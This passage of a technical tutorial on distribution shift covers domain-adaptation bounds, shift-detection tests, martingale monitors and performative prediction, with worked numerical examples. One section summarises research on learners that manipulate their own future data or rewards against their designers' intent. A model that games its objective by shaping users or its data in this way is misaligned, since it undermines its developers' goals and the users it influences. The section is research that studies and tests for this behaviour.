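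A developer who assumes covariate shift can also calculate the new prevalence in two ways. One is to average the old posterior over the new inputs. The other, which Tasche proposes as a cross-check, adds up the importance weights of the sick people in the training data. The weights are $0.235/0.55\approx0.427$ for an alarm and $0.765/0.45=1.7$ for no alarm, so the prevalence is

$$0.45\times0.427+0.05\times1.7\approx27.7\%.$$

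If the two estimates disagree, the developer has estimated the posterior or the weights badly. Agreement is not evidence of covariate shift, because both calculations assume it.

The figure of 28% can also be wrong if covariate shift holds for a finer measurement behind the test result but not for the result itself. In an example from Tasche's 2022 paper, a marker is normally distributed in training with variance 1 in each of two classes, with mean 0 in one and 1.5 in the other. The class with the higher mean makes up 30% of the training population. In deployment, the marker's overall mean is 2.5 and its overall variance is the same as in training. If covariate shift holds for the marker, that class's prevalence in deployment is about 76%. A developer who recorded only whether the marker exceeded 0.75, and assumed covariate shift for that result, would calculate 56%.

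### A bound on the deployment error

Even if unlabelled data do not determine the deployment error, they might limit it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for problems with two classes and the 0–1 loss. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that the training algorithm can choose from. Every model $h$ in the set satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P_X,Q_X)+\lambda.$$

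The divergence $d$ compares the input distributions $P_X$ and $Q_X$, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single model on both populations:

$$d(P_X,Q_X)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|P(h(X)\ne h'(X))-Q(h(X)\ne h'(X))\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_P(h')+R_Q(h')\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves the minimum in $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong about a deployment case, either $h^*$ is wrong about it too or the two models disagree, so $R_Q(h)\le R_Q(h^*)+Q(h\ne h^*)$. By the definition of $d$, the two models disagree at most $\frac12d$ more often in deployment than in training. They disagree in training only when at least one of them is wrong, so $P(h\ne h^*)\le R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

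The divergence covers only events on which two models in $\mathcal{H}$ could disagree. Total variation covers all events, so it would give a looser bound, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their divergence can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two groups. If it misclassifies 40% of each group, half the divergence is 0.2. The classifier must separate inputs according to whether some pair of models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagrees on them. Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, and using a worse one underestimates the divergence.

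Estimation also adds a term for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each population, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of models is. For a small set with $v=10$ and a failure probability of 5%, this term is 57 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each population and about 7 with a million. Large neural networks usually have much higher VC dimensions, so for them the bound is more useful as an account of what matters than as a number.

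The screening test shows how loose the bound can be even with unlimited data. Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains the four possible rules: follow the test, reverse it, call everyone sick, or call everyone healthy.

| | If prior shift holds | If covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 15% | 15% |
| Half the divergence | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| $\lambda$ | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Upper bound on deployment error | 81% | 74.3% |
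| Actual deployment error | 19.5% | 12.8% |

The first two rows are the same in both columns because the developer can calculate them from the available data. The value of $\lambda$ differs because it includes the deployment error $R_Q(h')$, which depends on deployment labels. Without those labels, the developer has to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues think this assumption is often reasonable. For example, people generally agree on what counts as spam, so one filter could suit both old and new users even if they receive different mail. Unlike covariate shift, the assumption allows the labelling rule to change, as long as some model does well under both versions. If no such model exists, they conclude, we cannot hope to find a good model for deployment by training only on the old data.

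### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm given labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data can, in general, do without conditions on the divergence and $\lambda$, even under covariate shift. If covariate shift holds, neither a small divergence alone nor a small $\lambda$ alone guarantees success. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, by the bound above, and adding covariate shift does not improve the worst case.

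One of their examples alternates training and deployment inputs along a line. Suppose there are 2,000 evenly spaced points. The odd-numbered points are training inputs, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are deployment inputs, all labelled 1. Each model predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. The divergence is tiny, since the shares of training and deployment inputs in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. A model that always predicts 0 has no training error but is wrong about every deployment case. Lowering the error on one set of points raises it by about as much on the other, so $\lambda$ is almost 1 and the bound still holds.

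No algorithm could detect the problem from these data. If the even-numbered points had the label 0 instead, the developer would see the same labelled and unlabelled inputs, but the model that always predicts 0 would make no errors. Training and deployment inputs never coincide in this example, but the problem would remain even if they could. If each missing point had a very small probability in training, the two distributions would overlap, but a sample of ordinary size would still almost never include one of those points.

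A small $\lambda$ does not help if the divergence is large. Suppose all training patients are under 60, all deployment patients are over 60, and patients under 60 have the disease exactly when a blood marker is above 5. One model uses the threshold of 5 for everyone, and another uses 8 for people over 60. Both are perfect on the training data. If one of them is also perfect in deployment, $\lambda$ is zero, but we cannot tell from the data which one it is.

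These theorems concern the worst case, and the alternating labels are an extreme example. Kpotufe and Martinet's guarantees for covariate shift assume that the posterior varies smoothly, which excludes labels that flip between neighbouring points, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Covariate shift is useful only with a further assumption that connects the labels of different inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that in a large input space, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples. Almost any labels would then be consistent with covariate shift. For example, a new photograph is almost never identical to a training photograph, so a fixed posterior for each exact image does not by itself determine the new label.

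They also warn against trusting importance weights on the basis of unlabelled data. A developer can see exactly the same data in two problems, yet reweighting greatly improves the model in one and severely damages it in the other. Suppose everyone in a data set has a certain symptom. In training, 90% are young and sick and 10% are old and healthy. In deployment, 90% are old. A model that must make the same prediction for everyone predicts "sick" if trained without weights and "healthy" if trained with them. If old people with the symptom are still healthy, weighting lowers the deployment error from 90% to 10%. If the few old people in the training data were unusual and the symptom now means disease at any age, weighting raises the error from 0% to 100%.

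The amount of data needed can be another obstacle. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner consider problems in which a small, known class contains a model that makes no errors in deployment. Even with very strong further assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the input space gets larger. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, and the number of labelled training examples needed is the same as in ordinary learning. Unlabelled data provably help in those settings, but only because the assumptions already connect the inputs to the labels.

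### Matching features when class priors differ

If the features have the same distribution in training and deployment, the divergence is zero, and the developer can try to lower the bound by minimising the training error. Many methods for deep networks learn such features, often by training one network to produce features from which a second network cannot distinguish old inputs from new ones. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that these methods can make deployment errors more frequent, because changing the features also changes $\lambda$.

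In their example, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have the label 1. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have the label 1. A model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either set. If a network adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But the inputs labelled 1 are now the upper half of the training set and the lower half of the deployment set. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right for one set and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%, and a model with no training error is wrong about every deployment case.

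They also prove a lower bound on the sum of the two error rates for any method that matches features when the class priors differ. The reason is easy to see if the match is perfect. A model that uses only the matched features predicts "sick" at the same rate $r$ in both populations. If the true shares of sick people are $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$, the model's error rate is at least $|r-\pi_P|$ in training and at least $|r-\pi_Q|$ in deployment. Therefore

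$$R_P+R_Q\ \ge\ |r-\pi_P|+|r-\pi_Q|\ \ge\ |\pi_P-\pi_Q|.$$

When prevalence is 50% in training and 5% in deployment, a model with the same alarm rate in both populations has error rates that add up to at least 45%. If it made no errors in training, it would be wrong about at least 45% of people in deployment. The original screening test's alarm rate differs between the populations, and its error rates of 15% in training and 19.5% in deployment add up to only 34.5%.

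Zhao and colleagues found that experiments on real data sets agreed with the theory. They recommend aligning the class priors as well as the features, for instance by reweighting the training classes. This requires an estimate of the new class prior, which unlabelled data can provide only under an assumption such as prior shift. Matching the features does not guarantee success even when the class priors are the same in both populations. In the example on the line, each class makes up half of each population, and the model still fails.

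### Tests for a change in the inputs

A more modest use of unlabelled data is to check whether the inputs have changed. A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. For one numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. With many inputs, developers can run this test on each one and limit false alarms, usually with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. They can also train a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and check whether its accuracy on held-out data is better than chance.

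Developers can also test for a change in the outputs of the model they already have. Under prior shift, a classifier with an invertible confusion matrix predicts the classes in different proportions whenever the class prior changes. How easily developers can detect this depends on the quality of the classifier. If the prevalence falls from 50% to 40%, the original screening test's alarm rate falls by 7 percentage points. The alarm rate of a weaker test, which flags 30% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, falls by only 1 point. If the old alarm rate is known exactly, an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level requires about 400 people with the original test and nearly 15,000 with the weaker one.

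Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered only the test images, by adding noise, by rotating, shifting and enlarging them, by making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, or by removing images of one class. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, used between 10 and 10,000 test images, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. The permitted false-alarm rate was 5%. The table shows, for some of the methods, the share of shifts each detected. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input, and the kernel test compares average features, as kernel mean matching does.

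| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Output of an untrained autoencoder, with a kernel test | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |

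The predicted probabilities gave the best results overall, even for shifts that were not prior shifts. This is convenient because any classifier that outputs probabilities can also be used to detect shift. Such a detector can miss changes, however, because many different images produce the same ten probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues concede that one can easily construct shifts that such a test cannot detect, though they expect these to be rare without an adversary.

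Detection rates varied widely between kinds of shift. These are the results for the predicted probabilities:

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small amount of noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Large amount of noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Medium rotation, movement and enlargement | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Removal of images from one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Removing images from one class is a pure prior shift, and it was among the hardest changes to detect, partly because the shift is small. Each class makes up about a tenth of the data, so even removing one completely changes the class prior by only about 10 percentage points.

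### Tests on tabular data

Most businesses use models on tables of records, and the tests rank differently on such data. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) used 21 classification data sets, including records of credit card fraud, electricity prices and insurance quotes. They trained a random forest on 1,000 cases from each and simulated ten types of shift. The table shows how often different tests detected some of these shifts with samples of 1,000.

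| Shift | Predicted probabilities | Each input separately | Domain classifier | Probabilities and inputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing part of the largest class | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Small amount of noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Keeping mainly cases close to the average | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Keeping majority cases that resemble the smallest class | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

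Tests on the inputs were better at detecting noise and most kinds of biased selection, while tests on the predicted probabilities were better at detecting prior shifts. Combining the two worked well on both. With samples of 2,000, the combination was correct in 83% of cases, compared with 75% for the inputs alone and 63% for the predicted probabilities alone. These figures include one comparison without a shift for each data set.

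Part of the improvement came from changing the threshold. The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the tests are related. With two classes, for example, the predicted probability of one class determines that of the other, so the two tests are the same. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt instead compared random halves of the old data 100 times and chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of these comparisons. For two-class problems, the average threshold rose from 0.025 to 0.089, which made real shifts easier to detect.

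They also replaced a growing share of the classifier's predictions with random ones, and the output test detected fewer shifts as the classifier got worse. This fits the arithmetic for the two screening tests. Even the best combination missed about two thirds of the removals from the largest class, so failing to detect a shift is weak evidence that the class prior has stayed the same.

### Monitoring over time

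A deployed model needs repeated checks, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Martingale tests avoid this problem by keeping a running score that, as long as nothing has changed, behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. That capital is unlikely ever to become very large, however long the gambler plays.

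Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, train a neural network to tell new data from old. If nothing has changed, its guesses are right half the time. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were correct, the score is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12e\big)^n}.$$

Each correct guess multiplies the score by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so the score tends to grow only if the network can recognise new data. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. Without a shift, the probability of an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

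This guarantee delays the alarm. If the network always guessed right, the score would reach 100 after 13 guesses. If it guessed right 60% of the time, the score would probably never reach 100, because this version tends to grow only when accuracy exceeds about 62%. Replacing $e$ with 1.5 in the formula would make the score more sensitive to weak shifts, but at 60% accuracy an alarm would still take about 230 guesses.

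Hindy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. They ran one monitor on the camera images and another on features of the system's output. They reasoned that a worn camera would change the images but not the distribution of the aircraft's position and heading errors, while a new airport would change both. The distinction matters because a worn camera needs replacing, while a new airport calls for more training data. Over 100 trials, the monitors identified a worn camera after an average of 15 steps and a new airport after 22, compared with 38 and 63 for an older martingale method. Neither method missed a shift or raised a false alarm.

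This diagnosis depended on knowing in advance what each fault would change. In another system, a worn camera could also distort the model's outputs, and the two faults would look alike. Neither monitor uses labels, so neither would detect a change in the actions that the same images require.

### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

A test on inputs measures the evidence that $Q(X)$ differs from $P(X)$, but it does not show whether the model now makes more errors. In the example that opened this section, any reasonable test would detect the fall in the alarm rate from 55% to 23.5%. The result would be the same under prior shift, which would have raised the error rate, and under covariate shift, which would have lowered it.

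If the alarm rate changed from 23.5% to 24%, a sample of a million people would leave almost no doubt that it had changed, but the change might have no practical importance. Rabanser and colleagues found a real example in MNIST, whose training and test images researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A statistical test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, but the difference did not noticeably harm the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and evaluated it on photographs taken from the opposite side. Statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

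Harmful shifts can also be undetectable without labels. After a pure concept shift, a test on the inputs or the model's outputs will raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt therefore left concept shift out of their comparison.

To find out whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones using one label for every 100 to 1,000 test images. Because the check covers only the inputs that have changed most, it can exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy and miss errors on inputs that look familiar. A random sample avoids both problems but needs more labels. With 100 random labels and a true error rate of 15%, the margin of error is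 about 7 percentage points.

### What a few labels add

A developer can use labels to settle questions that no amount of unlabelled data could. In the opening example, 19% of people with an alarm are sick under prior shift and 82% under covariate shift. The developer could follow up ten randomly chosen people with an alarm, then choose prior shift if fewer than five were sick and covariate shift otherwise. If one of the two assumptions is true, this rule picks the wrong one less than 3% of the time. A hundred labels from the whole population would be less decisive if the developer looked only at the error rate, because the rates under the two assumptions, 19.5% and 12.8%, are less than two standard errors apart.

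The same idea works with richer inputs. Under covariate shift, new cases with a given input should have each label as often as similar cases did in training. Under prior shift, the inputs within each class should have the same distribution as before, which a two-sample test can check using a random labelled sample from deployment. If both predictions fail, neither correction is justified. However, small samples can detect only large discrepancies. Ten labels easily distinguish 19% from 82%, but distinguishing 19% from 14% with reasonable confidence would take about 450.

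A developer can also use the new labels for training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse models that minimise a weighted average of the errors on the two labelled samples,

$$\alpha\,\hat R_Q(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat R_P(h).$$

The expected value of this average differs from the true deployment error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\frac12d+\lambda)$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this bias but makes the estimate less stable, because it relies more on the small deployment sample. In their analysis, the best $\alpha$ depends on the divergence, the sizes of the two samples and the richness of the set of models. When they trained classifiers to recognise positive and negative opinions in text, intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than using only the old data, only the new data or counting every example equally.

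## What if the deployed system causes the shift?

Every method so far assumes that $Q$ would be the same whichever model the developer chose. This assumption fails when people act on predictions, and a labelled sample from deployment then describes the world only under the model that was running at the time. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers risky. The higher payments make default more likely, so $Q(Y\mid X)$ depends on the bank's model. Applicants may also close credit lines to improve their scores, which changes $Q(X)$ without making anyone more likely to repay.

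Some systems change what gets recorded as well as how people behave. Patrols sent to places where a model predicts crime may deter offences, but if officers also record more of the offences that remain, recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls. In recommender systems, users give feedback only on the items they are shown, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes this from a loop in which the suggestions change what users like. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites findings that users of language models reword their prompts to get better answers, and use a model less after they notice its errors.

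### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. They replace the fixed distribution $Q$ with a distribution $Q_\theta$ that depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. The expected loss in deployment is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q_\theta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big],$$

and $\theta$ now appears twice, in the predictions and in the data. If $Q_\theta$ is the same for every $\theta$, the model has no influence and any shift is environmental.

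This double role leads to two definitions of a good model. A stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data would not change it. An optimal model has the lowest loss after the world has responded:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_{\theta_{\text{stable}}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big],\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{PR}(\theta).$$

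One of their examples, retold here as a video platform, shows the difference. Half of the users are fans of a sport. The platform predicts that a fan will watch a sports video with probability $0.5+\theta$ and that anyone else will watch it with probability $0.5-\theta$. It displays the video more prominently to people with higher predictions, so the true probabilities are $0.5\pm(0.2+0.25\,\theta)$, with the plus sign for fans. Each retraining sets the new $\theta$ to $0.2+0.25\,\theta$. Starting from $\theta=0$, the values are 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, and they approach the stable value of $0.2/0.75\approx0.267$. At that value, the model correctly predicts that 76.7% of fans will watch.

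With squared error as the loss, the optimal value is 0.4. The model with this value predicts 90% for fans, although only 80% watch. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 compared with 0.179), because it makes the two groups' behaviour more extreme and therefore easier to predict. In this setting, a developer should not always want a lower loss.

The two models differ because the predictions change how variable the outcomes are. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that, in a simple regression problem, retraining reaches the optimum if the model affects only the average of the data, but not if it also affects the spread.

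### When repeated retraining converges

Developers usually respond to any shift by retraining on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. As a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data.
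- The world's response is weak. If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$, where $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

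Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. The model is a single number trained with squared error, so each retraining sets the prediction to the latest average delay. For this loss $\gamma=\beta$, so retraining converges if an extra minute in the prediction changes the average delay by less than a minute.

| Prediction (minutes) | Weak response: delay = 18 − 0.5 × prediction | Strong response: delay = 30 − 1.5 × prediction |
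|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 retraining | 13 | 15 |
| After 2 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| After 3 | 12.25 | 18.75 |
| After 4 | 11.9 | 1.9 |

Both columns have a stable prediction of 12 minutes, which would come true if the app announced it. Each retraining moves the prediction closer to 12 minutes under the weak response and further away under the strong response.

Sometimes no stable model exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates forever between 1 and 0 and is wrong each time, with a squared error of 1. A developer who stopped retraining and always predicted one half would have a squared error of 0.25.

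They also simulated a bank using real data on 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. They assumed the rule for how people responded.

Including data from earlier rounds can stabilise retraining without weakening the response. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. If the traffic app gave equal weight to the last two rounds of data, its predictions under the strong response would be 10, 15, 11.3, 10.3, 13.8 and 11.9, and the swings would gradually die away.

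*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) instead uses a penalty on large predictions. Adding the square of the prediction to the loss halves each new prediction, and under the strong response the app settles at about 8.6 minutes. That prediction is wrong, since the actual delay is then 17.1 minutes, but a developer who knows the strength of the response can calculate the stable prediction of 12 minutes from the 8.6. Two retrainings are enough to measure that strength. In the last column of the table, the prediction rises by 5 and then falls by 7.5, so the ratio of the changes is −1.5.

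### Algorithms that benefit from their own influence

In the video example, the platform could lower its loss by making people more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning algorithms start doing this when their designers do not intend it. The paper uses "auto-induced shift" to mean a shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour.

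In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. When both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and loses a full point in the next. The designers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should defect.

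Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had improved their own future data scored better and were copied, so large populations often failed the tests, even though the loss and rewards were unchanged.

Failures also occurred without selection over longer periods. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test in three of five runs without any population, and cooperated 80–90% of the time. When an agent rarely changes its behaviour, one cooperative move usually follows another, so the method credits the current move with a reward that came from the previous one.

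Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Recommendations always shift users in this simulation by design, so the results show that the choice of training method can enlarge such a shift, but not how large the effect is in a real news feed.

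The proposed remedy moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change a learner makes benefits another learner. This reduced failures in the two tests to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

### Retraining on conversations with users

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI systems that developers retrain on user interactions. In the model, users strategically adapt their behaviour, and their prompts only partly reveal what they want. The developers retrain "greedily", always adopting whatever looks best in the data so far and never experimenting. The paper finds two ways this retraining can fail, even though it assumes that the system and its users want the same outcome.

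The system can settle on an outcome that isn't the best available because it stops trying the alternatives. This has a positive probability in every version of the problem. Suppose a programming assistant can answer a request with an explanation, which helps 80% of the time, or with finished code, which helps 60% of the time. After three tries of each, there is a 10% chance that at most one explanation has helped. If the code has done better, a greedy system gives only code from then on. The measured success rate for code settles near 60%, and the system collects no more data to correct its low estimate for explanations.

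The other failure is deterioration, in which the system ends up worse than it was before any retraining. This happens only in some versions of the problem, but in those versions it still happens if the numbers change slightly. Both results come from a simplified model, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are in commercial products.

Hardt is more optimistic about retraining. If clicks depend 90% on an item's position in the ranking and 10% on its quality, the influence of the initial ranking shrinks by 10% with each retraining, and the ranking eventually reflects quality alone. The same arithmetic applies to a language model trained on 10% fresh human text and 90% its own output. If the developer also keeps all the text generated in earlier rounds, the error shrinks far more slowly, and halving what remains takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have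 already passed.

The two analyses are compatible because Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round and requires every relevant input to keep appearing, which is a form of overlap. The programming assistant violates this requirement when it stops giving explanations, and so does a recommender that never shows some of its items.

### Telling an outside cause from a self-made one

Most deployed systems face both changes they cause and changes that would happen without them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The population ages whether or not anyone uses the model, but a warning from the model can lead doctors to treat a patient earlier and prevent the return.

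Observing the data over time does not separate shift caused by the system from shift caused by the environment. Suppose roadworks add three minutes to every delay after the traffic app's first retraining. Under the strong response, the predictions are then 10, 15 and 10.5, and the ratio of the changes is −0.9 instead of −1.5. The developer would wrongly conclude that retraining will converge. Hardt confirms that the ratio no longer measures the response once the environment also drifts.

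An experiment can separate the effect of the warnings from outside causes. Suppose that 20% of patients returned to hospital before the model was deployed. A year later, the rate is 15% among patients whose doctors see the warnings and 18% in a randomly chosen group whose doctors do not. Ageing and other outside causes affect both groups equally, so they account for the fall from 20% to 18%, and the warnings account for the other 3 percentage points. With 5,000 patients in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points. The second group also shows how often patients return without a warning, which is the risk the model is supposed to predict. However, some patients in that group go without a warning that might have helped them.

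The comparison is misleading if the model's effects reach the group without it. Drivers with and without a traffic app sit in the same traffic, so both groups have the same delays and the app appears to have no effect. Randomising whole cities instead of drivers would avoid most of this problem. Short experiments can also mislead. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows that after a change of algorithm, the mix of users takes time to settle as some leave and others join, and measurements from this period are biased indicators of long-term performance.

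Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test that varies the predictions themselves. For some incoming cases, the test replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, which assigns one class to some regions of the input space and the other class to the rest, and swaps the two at regular intervals. If cases of a class become more common wherever the pattern currently predicts that class, the predictions are causing the change. In simulations without any such influence, the false-alarm rate was between 0% and 20%. The test worked despite most changes from other causes, but not sudden ones that came faster than the swaps, and it failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. No data set with drift known to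 be caused by predictions was available, so the researchers added the drift artificially.

They also ran a standard drift detector that flags a rising error rate, and it missed the drift the model caused in every scenario. The feedback often made the model more accurate, so the error rate didn't rise.

A developer who cannot separate the causes may still want to know whether retraining will keep up with them. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round $t$ as a mixture,

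$$Q_{t,\theta}=(1-a_t)\,Q_\theta+a_t\,O_t,$$

where $O_t$ is a distribution that changes for outside reasons and $a_t$ is its share. The outside part dilutes the feedback, so retraining now needs only $\varepsilon<\gamma/\big((1-a)\beta\big)$, where $a$ is the smallest share in any round. Under the strong response, the traffic app's predictions would stop diverging if more than a third of its data came from journeys that its predictions did not affect.

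However, the stable model now moves whenever $O_t$ does, and retraining always lags one round behind. Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit records in which some people adjusted their features to the model and others did not. Giving the second group a larger share of the population reduced the excess loss from retraining when that group stayed the same, but increased it when the group changed at random in every round.

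## Do the shifts seen in practice fit the assumptions?

Researchers need labels from before and after a shift to find out which part of the distribution changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, had such labels for five large tables of census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. Where accuracy fell sharply, most of the drop usually came from a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the distribution that covariate shift assumes is fixed.

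### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

The split comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ under the training posterior, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected loss on the same input under the deployment posterior. Nobody can compare the two for an input that occurs in only one population. The method therefore uses a shared input distribution $S$ with density $s(x)\propto p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in training and deployment. This density is high only where both $p$ and $q$ are. The change in loss is then

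$$R_Q-R_P=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)-R_P(X)]}_{P(Y\mid X)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

In the earlier example of importance weighting, the share of patients under 60 fell from 80% to 40%, and the model's error rate was 5% for these patients and 15% for older ones. Suppose the error rate for older patients also rises to 25% in deployment. The overall error rate then rises from 7% to 17%. By the formula for $s$, 64% of patients in the shared distribution are under 60.

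| Part of the loss | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, from training to shared | $(0.64\times5+0.36\times15)-7$ | 1.6 |
| $P(Y\mid X)$ | $0.36\times(25-15)$ | 3.6 |
| Inputs, from shared to deployment | $17-(0.64\times5+0.36\times25)$ | 4.8 |

The change in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounts for 36% of the loss here, but that share depends on the choice of $S$. The middle term would be 2 points if it used the training inputs instead of $S$, and 6 points if it used the deployment inputs. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little between several definitions of $S$, but all of those definitions give more weight to inputs that are common in both populations.

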